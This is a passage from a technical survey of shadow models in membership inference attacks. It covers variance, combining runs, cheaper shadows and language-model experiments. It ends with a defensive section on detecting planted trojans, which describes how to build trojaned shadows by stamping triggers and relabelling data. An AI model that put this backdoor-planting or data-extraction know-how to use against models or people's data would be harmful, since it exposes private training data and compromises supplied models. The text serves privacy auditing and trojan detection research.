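The more quantities a test estimates for each record, the more shadows it needs. In an extreme case, Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, 2025) adapted LiRA to use the loss on every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, along with the correlations between those losses. For a text of 128 tokens, the full table of variances and correlations contains 8,256 separate numbers, and they trained 484 shadows to get a reference estimate of it. They got good approximations with far fewer shadows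 by pulling the estimate towards a simpler pattern and using the same table for IN and OUT shadows. Sharing the table helped most when shadows were scarce, since it doubles the number of scores behind each estimate.

Bai and colleagues' experiments show what the extra shadows are worth. Their figures for ordinary, separately trained shadows of the ResNet-18 design are:

| Attack and data | Shadows | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
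|---|---|---|---|
| Full LiRA, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.69 | 11% |
| | 128 | 0.71 | 16% |
| Full LiRA, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0.90 | 34% |
| | 128 | 0.95 | 55% |
| OUT-only LiRA, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.51 | 6% |
| | 64 | 0.57 | 11% |
| OUT-only LiRA, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 0.73 | 22% |
| | 64 | 0.81 | 36% |

In each pair, 32 times as many shadows raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.08 and the true positive rate by about half or more. A handful of shadows is therefore enough to tell whether a model leaks, but identifying particular members with few false alarms takes dozens or hundreds.

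### Resampling one set of shadows

If a tester trains N shadows, repeatedly averages a random k of them, and reports how much the averages vary, the result understates the uncertainty because the subsets overlap. This method is tempting because training a second set of shadows takes a lot of compute.

A random subset of k of the N shadows includes any given shadow with probability k/N, so two independently drawn subsets both include it with probability (k/N)². The two subsets therefore share N × (k/N)² = k²/N shadows on average. Each shared shadow adds s²/k² to the covariance of the two subsets' averages, for a total of s²/N. Dividing by the variance of each average, s²/k, gives a correlation of k/N.

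The spread that the tester sees between subsets is therefore too small by a factor of √(1 − k/N). With 64 shadows and s = 2:

| Subset size (k) | Shadows that two subsets share | Correlation | Real spread of the average | Spread seen between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 48 | 36 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
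| 64 | 64 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the last row every subset is the whole set, so the observed spread is zero and the result looks certain. For the other rows, dividing the observed spread by √(1 − k/N) corrects it. The corrected spread measures only the uncertainty in the average. The prediction error also includes the hidden model's own spread of 2, which is several times larger.

A similar overlap affects the 256 tests of Jebreel and colleagues, any two of which share 254 shadows. The variation between tests shows how much hidden models differ, but it is a poor guide to how the results would change with a fresh set of shadows. Jebreel and colleagues later repeated the whole procedure 12 times, and the thresholds varied more across all the runs than within a single run.

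A simple remedy is to divide the shadows into groups that share no models. Someone with 256 shadows can make four groups of 64 and run the whole test with each, including the choice of threshold. Each test will be slightly weaker than one with all 256, but the differences between their results will show how much the outcome depends on the particular shadows.

### Several architectures

The calculation so far assumes that the shadows have the hidden model's architecture. Suppose instead that the tester doesn't know the hidden model's family, and that the average score on a record varies from family to family with a spread of t. The tester trains m shadows in each of F families. (F here is a number of families, not the false positive rate.) The variance of the prediction error is then

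t² + s² + t²/F + s²/(Fm).

The t² and s² terms describe the hidden model: its family may be unusual, and it may be an unusual member of its family. Nothing the tester does can reduce them. The t²/F term shrinks only with more families, while s²/(Fm) shrinks with the total number of shadows. With s = 2 and t = 2:

| Families (F) | Shadows in each (m) | Total shadows | Spread of the prediction error |
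|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 3.01 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 2.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 2.88 |

Four shadows from four different families predict the hidden model better than 64, or any other number, from one family, because even unlimited shadows from one family would leave a spread of 3.46. With unlimited families, the spread could fall no lower than 2.83.

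Knowing the hidden model's architecture helps even more, because the t terms disappear when all the shadows share it. With 64 such shadows, the spread is 2.02. The formula also assumes that the hidden model's family is a random pick from the same range of families as the shadows, so the error could be much larger if its design is unlike any of them.

The tester can estimate t from the shadows. The variance of the family averages is about t² + s²/m, so subtracting s²/m leaves an estimate of t². Suppose s is 2 and four families with 16 shadows each have average scores of 3, 4, 6 and 7 on a record. The variance of those averages is 3.33, and subtracting 4/16 gives 3.08, so t is about 1.8. An estimate from four families is rough, but averaging t² over many records makes it more reliable. If t is much smaller than s, as it may be for close relatives such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, extra families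 add little.

When families of shadows differ in size, the tester should average the results within each family and then average those averages. Otherwise, a family of 60 shadows will count for more than a family of four just because its shadows were easier to train.

### Do two runs flag the same records?

Jebreel and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of records that both runs flag divided by the number that at least one run flags. Two equally long lists with a similarity of 50% have two thirds of their records in common. For example, if two runs each flag 300 records and 200 of them are the same, they flag 400 different records between them, so the similarity is 200/400, or 50%.

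Wang and colleagues kept the hidden model fixed and rebuilt each attack six times with different seeds, setting every run's threshold to give a false positive rate of 10%. For the six attacks that involve randomness, the average similarity between runs was below 0.4 across their data sets and architectures. The plain loss threshold scored 1 only because it involves no random choices, so it makes the same mistakes in every run.

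Agreement between runs was highest on CIFAR-100, where the hidden models were more overfitted and more members stood out clearly. Using more shadows increased agreement only slightly. For attacks that train a classifier on the shadows' outputs, randomness in training that classifier caused some of the disagreement, and using the same shadows in every run raised the similarity by only 8% to 12%.

Jebreel and colleagues tested whether the same people would be exposed if the owner trained the model again, whereas Wang and colleagues tested whether two attackers would accuse the same people on the basis of one model. Jebreel's team did 12 runs on CIFAR-10 with identical settings, training 256 new models each time and using each model in turn as the hidden model. They counted a record as flagged in a run if the test correctly identified it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

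At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the lists from two runs were 49.8% similar on average. Across all 12 runs, 367 records were on every list and 4,833 were on at least one, a similarity of 7.6%. At the looser rate of 0.1%, the similarity was 52.1% for two runs and 15.2% for all 12.

Some of the fall from 50% to 7.6% is unavoidable, because each additional run can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. If each record in a fixed group independently had a 67% chance of being on any one list, two lists would have a similarity of about 50%, and 12 lists would have less than 1%. The observed 7.6% is higher, which suggests that the test finds a core of records nearly every time and a much larger number only occasionally.

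Small changes to the settings made agreement between runs worse. Jebreel and colleagues tried different batch sizes, dropout rates and augmentation, another architecture, and transfer learning. Across 16 runs covering four configurations, the similarity was 2.5%. Agreement also stayed low when they required stronger evidence within each run. When they kept only records with no false positives in a run, the similarity across 12 runs was 1.9%. Requiring between two and five correct detections raised it to about 3.2% at best, and requiring 64 left no record common to all 12 runs.

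Results for individual records are similarly unstable in language models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* found that the chance of detecting a given member varied considerably across 64 hidden models.

### Ranking is steadier than flagging

Jebreel and colleagues also ranked all 50,000 records in each run by exposure. They measured a record's exposure as its median log likelihood ratio across the models trained on it, minus the median across the models that were not. The rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 83.5%, where 100% means the same order and 0% means no relation.

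Ranking also gave steadier lists. To compare it with flagging, they chose the length of the ranked list so that both methods had the same number of records in common across all 12 runs:

| Method | Records on all 12 lists | Records on at least one list | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at a 0.001% false positive rate | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% |
| Take the top 2.24% | 368 | 2,280 | 16.1% |
| Flag at a 0.1% false positive rate | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% |
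| Take the top 10.38% | 2,749 | 8,101 | 33.9% |

For the same core of records, the ranked lists contained about half as many records that appeared on some lists but not others. Part of this advantage probably comes from using the median. A single overconfident model can put a record on the flagged list, but it has almost no effect on the median of 128 models.

The ranking is much less stable at the top, the part that interests an auditor most. Any two runs' lists of the top 1% (500 records) shared 330 records on average, and only 134 records were on all 12 lists. Among the records two lists shared, the correlation in order was only 53%. Records that made the top 1% in one run but not in another usually missed by a small margin. About 70% of them were still in the top 3% of the other run, and about 90% were in its top 6%. An auditor who wants to protect the 500 most exposed records would therefore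 do well to protect the top 3,000.

This ranking measures how much a record is at risk if a model is trained on it, not whether the hidden model was trained on it. An owner can use it to decide which records to remove or protect. An outsider who wants to know whose records were in the training data must instead rank records by the likelihood ratio computed from the hidden model's output, and that ranking depends on the single random draw that produced the hidden model.

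### Union, majority or intersection

After several runs against one hidden model, a tester can combine the lists of flagged records in three ways. The union keeps every record that any run flagged, the intersection keeps only records that every run flagged, and a majority vote keeps records that more than half of the runs flagged. Wang and colleagues call the members in the union an attack's coverage and the members in the intersection its stability.

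The choice makes an enormous difference to borderline records. With six runs, a majority means at least four:

| Chance that one run flags the record | Union | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | 98% | 53% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 47% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The same arithmetic applies to members and non-members, so a union collects the runs' false alarms along with the members they correctly identify. An intersection removes nearly all false alarms that come from unlucky shadows. None of the three rules helps when the hidden model happens to give a non-member a very high score. Every run uses that score, so every run will probably flag the record.

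In Wang and colleagues' experiments, with each run's false positive rate at 1%, the union of several runs found about five times as many members as a single run for three of the attacks, but it also flagged more non-members. With each run's false positive rate at 10%, the intersection had a precision above 95% for three attacks, including LiRA. For most attacks, though, the intersection contained fewer than 50 of the 15,000 members at a false positive rate of 1% per run, and fewer than 10 at 0.1%. Most of the gain in precision came from the first six runs.

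They then compared the rules at the same final false positive rate. The next table gives the share of members found when that rate is 0.1%. For the last three rows, they combined the runs of each of four attacks (LiRA, Attack R, difficulty calibration, and an attack that tracks how the loss changes during training) and then took the union of the four resulting lists.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
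|---|---|---|
| LiRA, one run | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| LiRA, union of six runs | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| LiRA, majority of six | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| LiRA, intersection of six | 1.1% | 8.7% |
| Four attacks, union of runs | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Four attacks, majority of runs | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Four attacks, intersection of runs | 5.0% | 28.0% |

Taking the union of LiRA's runs gained almost nothing, because holding the final false positive rate to 0.1% forced each run to be stricter. The majority and the intersection at least doubled the share of members found. Combining different attacks usually helped more than repeating one, since different attacks tend to find different members. No rule was always best. On CINIC-10, the union and the majority of the four attacks' runs each found 1.4% of the members, while the intersection found 0.9%.

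These gains are upper limits for an outsider, because Wang and colleagues tried 100 thresholds for the individual runs and measured each result with the true membership labels, which an outsider would not have. Repeating runs also means training more shadows, so six runs of 20 shadows should be compared with a single run of 120.

### Reporting a result that depends on chance

The best way to combine runs depends on what the list is for. An owner deciding which records to protect can accept false alarms and should use the union or a long ranked list. Anyone accusing a company of training on a particular person's data should use the intersection, along with a measured false positive rate. For general testing, the majority is a reasonable compromise. A report should always name the rule and the number of runs, because "200 vulnerable records" could mean 200 records flagged in at least one of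 12 runs or 200 flagged in all of them.

Whenever possible, the report should rank the records as well as list them, giving each record's median, best and worst rank across the runs. Readers can then tell the records that are always near the top from those that got there only once.

The report should also give the spread of the overall results, from complete runs with new shadows and new thresholds. With only three or four runs, an estimated standard deviation is itself wrong by about 40% to 50%, so it is better to print every run's true and false positive rates. Two kinds of spread are useful:

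- Repeating the test on the same hidden model with new shadows shows how far the verdict on that model depends on the tester's luck.
- Repeating it on newly trained hidden models shows how much the training recipe leaks in general, which matters to an owner who retrains the model regularly.

An outsider can measure the first kind directly but can only estimate the second, by treating some of the shadows as the hidden model. In both cases, a difference between two attacks or two defences means little if it is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same attack or defence.

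## Cutting the cost, and shadows of language models

Training a shadow usually takes about as much compute as training the hidden model did, so a test with 256 shadows takes about 256 times as much. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, timed LiRA with 256 shadows on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It took 14 hours on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about six days on CIFAR-10 and nearly twelve on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, all but about five minutes went on training the shadows. Researchers who lack the computing power for this often compare their new attacks with a version of LiRA that uses 64 or 128 shadows, which can make the new attacks look better than they are.

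Researchers have reduced the computation that shadow models require by sharing parts between shadows, training a few shadows to copy the hidden model, estimating most shadows instead of training them, and using tests that need few shadows.

### Sharing parts between shadows

After their disappointing experiment with copied shadows, Bai and colleagues built SHAPOOL, which trains many shadows inside one network. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer has several interchangeable blocks (the experts) and an input passes through only some of them. With four layers of four experts, and one expert active in each layer, there are 4⁴ = 256 routes through the network, each of which can act as a shadow.

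An ordinary mixture of experts learns to send each input to the experts that suit it best, so each route would specialise in one kind of record. SHAPOOL instead assigns records to routes at random before training and keeps the assignment fixed. Training also adds small penalties for similarity between routes. Each route is trained on much less data than an independent shadow would be, so the routes that will serve as shadows get a short extra round of training on about a tenth of the pool.

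One such network takes about as long to train as four ordinary shadows. The next table compares four of these networks, with 64 routes drawn from each, against ordinary shadows (128 for full LiRA and 64 for the other attacks). All the models are ResNet-18.

| Attack and data | Hours, ordinary | Hours, shared | True positive rate at 1% false positives, ordinary | Same, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
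| Full LiRA, CIFAR-10 | 33.7 | 4.0 | 16% | 14% |
| Full LiRA, CIFAR-100 | 30.7 | 3.9 | 55% | 53% |
| OUT-only LiRA, CIFAR-10 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 11% | 13% |
| OUT-only LiRA, CIFAR-100 | 15.4 | 1.6 | 36% | 37% |
| RMIA, CIFAR-100 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 53% | 53% |

Across three architectures, sharing cut LiRA's training time by 82% to 91%. The largest drop was from 36% to 31%, for full LiRA on CIFAR-100 with a different architecture.

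The routes share experts, so they are not independent shadows. Two random routes have one of their four experts in common on average, and only about a third of pairs have none. Drawing more than 32 routes from one network barely improved the attack, while training more networks helped. An estimate of an average's uncertainty should therefore not treat 256 routes as 256 independent shadows. The tester also has to rebuild the hidden model's architecture with expert layers, and Bai and colleagues warn that the method may do worse when data is scarce.

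### Shadows that imitate the hidden model

Ordinary shadows contain no information about the random draw that produced the hidden model, so averaging more of them can't remove the hidden model's own spread. Du and colleagues therefore use the hidden model's answers, which do contain such information. They justify this with the law of total variance, which implies that E[Var(z | o)] ≤ Var(z), where z is a shadow's score on a record and o is the set of the hidden model's answers. On average, knowing the answers can't increase the variance of the score.

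Their offline attack, IMIA, works as follows:

1. Query the hidden model with the tester's own records and keep the full list of probabilities for each.
2. Train a new model for 100 passes over a random subset of those records to reproduce the hidden model's probabilities, not the correct labels. The training compares the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, with extra weight on the correct class and the likeliest wrong one. With 100 classes, each of those two counts 11 times as much as any other class. The result is an imitation of how the hidden model treats records it did not train on.
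3. In each class, find the 100 records on which the hidden model has the lowest loss. Train the imitation on these for 20 more passes, using the correct labels. It now shows how the hidden model would treat records it did train on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are ten pairs of OUT and IN models.
5. For the record in question, average the OUT models' scores to get m_out. No IN model has trained on this record, so average their scores on the step 3 records of the same class to get m_in. If the hidden model's score is s, the evidence for membership is (s − m_out)² − (s − m_in)².

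In the worked example for LiRA, the OUT mean was 3, the IN mean was 6 and the hidden model scored 5.5. IMIA's formula gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. Dividing this by twice the variance (2 × 1.5² = 4.5) gives 1.33, the same log likelihood ratio as before. IMIA's score is therefore equivalent to LiRA's with one fixed variance for all records, so IMIA needs fewer shadows.

The table shows the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. PMIA, the strongest earlier offline attack in the comparison, also uses other records as substitutes for the missing IN scores, but with ordinary shadows.

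| Attack | Hours on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Shopping styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline LiRA | 142 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 0.06% |
| Offline PMIA | 143 | 1.8% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Offline IMIA, 10 imitations | 6.7 | 3.4% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Full LiRA | 142 | 2.6% | 18.0% | 11.3% |
| Full IMIA, 10 imitations | 7.0 | 3.6% | 19.8% | 16.6% |

IMIA found more members than the older attacks with about a twentieth of the computation. Its advantage may be smaller in other settings, because full LiRA's 2.6% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 8.4% that Carlini and colleagues reported for a different architecture. Much of the gain comes from the imitation. When Du and colleagues used ordinary shadows in the same procedure, the offline result on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.4% to 1.5%.

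Imitations work for only one hidden model, whereas a tester can reuse ordinary shadows on any number of models trained with the same recipe. An owner who audits a new version every month would have to train new imitations each time. IMIA also depends on seeing the hidden model's probabilities. When the imitations learned only from its top choice, the offline result on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.0%. Using data from a different source also weakened the attack noticeably, while using the wrong architecture had little effect.

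### Estimating shadows instead of training them

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, reduced the computation needed for shadow models in property inference. In their example, a bank wants to share a telemarketing model without revealing whether more than 5% of the customers in its training data had defaulted on a loan. The bank simulates an attacker, who would need hundreds of shadow models trained on data with different default rates, and then adjusts its model until the attack fails.

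Yang and colleagues trained 100 shadows and estimated another 400. They made four altered versions of each shadow's training set by shuffling or replacing up to 1,000 entries. They then estimated how the shadow's parameters θ would change if it trained on the altered data:

θ′ ≈ θ − (1/n) H⁻¹ (sum of new gradients − sum of old gradients).

Here n is the number of training records, and the gradients measure how the loss on each altered record, before and after the alteration, changes with the parameters. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over the training records curves. For example, a model might have a single parameter θ, the mean of ten numbers, fitted with the loss (θ − x)²/2. The gradient for a number x is θ − x, and H is 1. Changing a 2 to a 7 changes the gradient by −5, so the formula raises θ by 0.5, which is exactly how much the mean rises.

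The formula is not exact for neural networks because its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and a neural network's loss usually has many. Yang and colleagues used it on a small network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. When the attacker could see the model's parameters, the whole defence took 142 seconds with estimated shadows and 544 seconds with 500 trained ones. The attack succeeded against 55% of the models defended using estimated shadows and 50% of those defended using trained shadows, which is the rate expected by chance. When the attacker could only query the model, the success rates were 52% and 50%. If each rate comes from the experiment's 100 random splits of the data, its standard error is about five percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance.

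This is only indirect evidence that the estimates are good, because it measures how well the defence works rather than how closely an estimated shadow matches a trained one. Membership inference would be a harder test, because each group of four estimated shadows starts from the same trained shadow and so probably lacks diversity, like the copied shadows that disappointed Bai and colleagues. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so a larger model would need further approximations.

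### Tests that need few shadows, and fine-tuned models

RMIA needs only the shadows' average output on each record, so it works with far fewer shadows. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting loss of accuracy in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (the conference version is *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*). On a language model with 140 million parameters, RMIA with four shadows had an AUC of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for LiRA with four and 0.683 for LiRA with 128. Choosing RMIA with four shadows over LiRA with 128 would therefore lower the AUC by 0.04 and require training 97% fewer shadows. LiRA was better than RMIA with one or two shadows and with more than 16.

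RMIA uses less computation for training but more for querying. Its score is the fraction of comparisons that a record passes, so a false positive rate of one in a million requires about a million comparison records.

Shadows take much less computation to train when the hidden model was fine-tuned from a public one, meaning that its developer continued training the public model on a smaller data set. Each shadow can start from the same public model, so the tester only has to do the fine-tuning. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind SHAPOOL, compared attacks on fine-tuned image classifiers in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*. LiRA was the strongest in most settings, and its results stopped improving at about 64 shadows. RMIA's results depended less on the number of shadows but never exceeded LiRA's. Most attacks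 weakened as the number of training examples per class grew. Whether the developer had retrained the whole network or only its last layer made little difference to the strongest attacks.

The exception was the inverse Hessian attack, which uses no shadow models but did considerably better than LiRA on a collection of medical images with many examples per class. However, it requires the model's parameters and every training record except the one being tested, which only the model's owner is likely to have.

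Fine-tuned language models can leak enough about their training data for simple tests to work. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.867 for the plain loss test on Mamba, a non-transformer language model. The paper's learned test needs a reference model and the hidden model's scores for its whole vocabulary, so it does not work on closed commercial services.

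### Thousands of language models

Hayes and colleagues ran the largest test of shadows on language models trained from scratch. They trained more than 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on data from C4, a public collection of web text. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each experiment they drew a fixed sample of texts and trained every model on a random half of it. The largest training sets held about 50 million texts.

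With the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA's AUC rose by 13.3% in relative terms when the number of shadows went from one to eight, by another 7.6% from eight to 64, and by only 0.2% from 128 to 256. This works out to an AUC of about 0.56 with one shadow, 0.63 with eight and 0.68 with 128 or more.

LiRA also did better with a different input from the one that works best on image classifiers. It reached an AUC of 0.678 using the model's loss on the text, but only 0.576 using the model's logits averaged over the text.

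Hayes and colleagues then attacked models of different sizes, using 128 shadow models for each. They trained every model for one epoch (one pass over its data) on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio recommended by a 2022 study of efficient training.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
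| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same result at every size because the data grew in proportion to the model. They suggest that small differences between training runs may have changed some results, and that scaling the data differently might give a steadier pattern. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models consistently leaked more.

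Repeating the data had a much stronger effect than size. Over ten epochs on 7 million texts, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. (Its first-epoch figure is lower than the table's 0.683, probably because the learning rates differed.) On about 524,000 texts, it rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and came close to 1 after 13. A 44-million-parameter model trained for two epochs on half the data had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one trained for a single epoch on all of it. A higher AUC did not always make individual texts easier to identify, since at very low false positive rates the later epochs sometimes gave lower true positive rates than the earlier ones.

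*EL-MIA* (2025) tested whether attackers can detect sensitive details, such as names, in training text. It also found that risk did not always rise with model size. After one or two epochs, a 1-billion-parameter model was the most exposed, but by the last epoch larger models were more exposed.

### How easily single predictions flip

Hayes and colleagues ran the attack 16 times for each model size in the fixed-data experiment, using a new set of 128 shadows and a different hidden model each time. The true positive rate varied most between runs for the larger models and at the lowest false positive rates. In one case the AUC was similar for all the hidden models, but the attack failed badly on one of them at low false positive rates. Because the shadows and the hidden model changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from the shadows and how much from the hidden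 model.

In a second experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of 16.8 million texts, and treated each in turn as the hidden model, with the rest as shadows. For every text, they recorded the probability LiRA gave that the text was a member, in each of the roughly 64 models trained on it. A probability above 0.5 counts as a correct guess. The average over all texts was 0.543, and the probabilities for a single text typically had a standard deviation of 0.143. If the probabilities for a text with that average and standard deviation follow a bell curve, LiRA would wrongly call it a non-member in about 38% of the models trained on it.

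Even LiRA's most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores against one model, 713 were members. Half of the texts in the test were members. If only 1% had been, about 2.4% of the texts flagged at the same true and false positive rates would have been members.

### Shadows of a real training run

The GPT-2-style models were trained on far less data for their size than many current models. OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 4 trillion tokens in its main training stage, or about 4,000 per parameter. The institute publishes its data, training recipe and intermediate versions, which allowed Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) to obtain an almost perfectly matched shadow in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*.

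They re-ran the model's next training stage, another 50 billion tokens, and replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks. The replacements came from 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The institute's own run, which served as the shadow, used the same data in the same order apart from the replaced chunks.

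Comparing the model's likelihoods with the shadow's distinguished documents the model had read once from those it had never seen with an AUC of 0.767, but it caught only 3.8% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. Adjusting for how predictable each token was raised that to 8.8%, and then setting a separate threshold for each source of documents raised it to 31.4%. Separate thresholds help because training on some documents changes the model's response to similar ones. Relative to the shadow, the model's likelihood rose for arXiv papers left out of the data, and this rise was larger than the extra rise for inserted papers over their partners. Without a comparison to similar documents, a tester could mistake this general improvement for evidence of membership.

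An outsider could not have the exact shadow, but a close substitute did almost as well. The substitute, another of the institute's runs trained on the same data in a different order, kept 92% of the AUC's advantage over chance, which puts its AUC at about 0.75. That is higher than any AUC Hayes and colleagues got from models trained for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter, even though they used 128 shadows. This is probably because the hidden model and its shadow started from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a partly trained model, and so shared most of the randomness in their training.

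Groups of documents were much easier to detect than single ones. With the exact shadow, a test with a 5% false positive rate needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. It needed 14 pairs with the run on reordered data and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the stage. Documents were also easier to detect when the model had read them repeatedly. For arXiv papers, at a 1% false positive rate, the test began to catch most of the papers it had trained on somewhere between four and eight readings.

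### Why tests without shadows are hard to trust

Most tests of commercial language models use no shadows because training one is too expensive. They rely instead on signs of membership, such as a low loss or unusually confident predictions of rare tokens. Some published tests of this kind report AUCs of about 0.8, but many used older texts as members and texts written after the model's training cutoff as non-members, so the two groups differed in topic and style. Banaei and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues in which classifiers with no access to the model beat the best reported attacks on several such benchmarks.

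*CheckMIABench* (2026) removes that difference by using the order of the training data. It uses a version of Pythia, a family of open language models, saved just before the end of its first epoch. Texts that the model had already been trained on are the members, and texts due later in the epoch are the non-members. Classifiers given only the texts could not tell the two groups apart. None of the attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

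A model can leak even if a test fails to detect it on a fair benchmark. On the documents read once in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, tests without a shadow stayed within 0.07 of chance, while the matched shadow reached 0.767. A test without a shadow can therefore give a false positive when the two groups of texts differ, and miss a real leak when they don't. Hayes and colleagues also say that how to set the false positive rate in practice is an unresolved problem.

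### What this implies for frontier models

Nobody outside the developer can train a matched shadow of a frontier model (one of the most capable current systems) because the training data and recipe are secret. The computation would also be too expensive for almost everyone. Even the developer would have to pay for another training run for each full-size shadow.

Hayes and colleagues gave their attacker 128 shadows, the hidden model's architecture and training settings, and a pool containing all of its training data. The attacker still could not reach an AUC of 0.7 under ordinary one-epoch training with about 20 tokens per parameter. An outsider who compares losses without shadows should not expect to do better on a similar model, so claims that a loss comparison has shown a particular article to be in a frontier model's pretraining data need strong supporting evidence.

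The results don't give a leakage estimate for frontier models, because the largest model tested had about 1 billion parameters and the AUCs vary too erratically with size to project a trend. Frontier models also differ in ways that could raise or lower leakage. More data per parameter should reduce the effect of any one text, but many texts appear on the web in several copies, and fine-tuning may repeat a small data set many times. Later training may not erase the evidence. When Banaei and colleagues put OLMo 2 1B through the rest of its official training, which turns it into an assistant, 89% of the average effect of reading a document remained.

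Membership inference is also a poor guide to whether a model will reproduce its training text. Hayes and colleagues checked the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores and found that extracting even the easiest member would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A low AUC doesn't rule out that a model has memorised a few widely copied passages word for word.

### Small models as guides to larger ones

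A developer can try out its data on a small model before paying to train a large one. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tested this on Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned a model, recorded which sequences it memorised, trained a classifier to predict those sequences, and tested the classifier on models of other sizes. They conclude that fine-tuning one small model may be enough to predict what larger models in the same family will memorise.

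Classifiers trained on larger models predicted what smaller models memorised better than the reverse. A classifier trained on the 14-billion-parameter model predicted what the smallest one memorised with an AUC of 0.999 on web text, 0.971 on computer code and 0.827 on chatbot conversations. Cutting the larger model's memorised examples to the smaller model's number barely changed the result, so the advantage did not come from having more examples to learn from. All these models belong to one family, so a developer with its own small models can use the method more easily than an outsider who has to guess which model is related to the hidden one.

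Small models can also supply the test records for an audit. An auditor can add artificial records, called canaries, to the training data and check whether their presence can be detected from the finished model. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), researchers generated canaries with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model family. They added ten copies of each to the fine-tuning data of the 12-billion-parameter version, and membership inference then identified them perfectly. The paper suggests this may have worked because the two models have the same pretraining data and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and similar architectures. Using the small model spares the auditor from generating canaries with the large one, though it isn't a shadow model here because it doesn't predict the large model's outputs.

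Researchers at AI developers have trained shadows too. Eight of the 16 researchers on Hayes and colleagues' study worked at Google DeepMind, although they attacked research models, not Google products. A developer could audit a product in the same way by training shadows of a smaller version on random halves of the real data. The uneven results across model sizes suggest testing several sizes, with more than one hidden model at each, before drawing any conclusion about the full-size product.

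## Checking a supplied model for a planted trojan

A buyer can use shadow models as labelled examples to check whether a supplier planted a trojan, because the buyer knows which shadow models have one. The supplied model takes the place of the hidden model, even if the buyer can read its parameters.

### From shadows to a detector

Xu and colleagues set out the procedure in 2019 under the name Meta Neural Trojan Detection. The buyer needs a small set of clean data for the same task and the ability to query the supplied model:

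1. Train many clean shadows on the clean data, each from different random starting weights.
2. Train as many trojaned shadows. For each one, invent a trojan, stamp its trigger on copies of some training records, change their labels to a chosen target class, and add them to the data.
3. Send the same few inputs (the queries) to every shadow, and join the outputs of each shadow into one row. With ten queries and ten classes, a row has 100 numbers.
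4. Label each row "clean" or "trojaned" and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.
5. Send the same queries to the supplied model and pass its row to the classifier. A high score suggests a trojan.

This kind of trojan detector needs many more shadows than membership inference does, because each shadow provides only one training example instead of one for every record. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadows, plus 256 of each for validation. At 12 seconds per shadow, the main set took about 14 hours on one graphics processor. Checking a supplied model then took under three milliseconds, and the same detector can check any number of models built for the same task.

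### Drawing trojans from a broad family

If every trojaned shadow had a white square in the bottom right corner as its trigger, the classifier could learn to detect that trojan and miss all others. Xu and colleagues instead draw each shadow's trojan at random from a broad family, a technique they call jumbo learning. The stamped version of an input x is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx).

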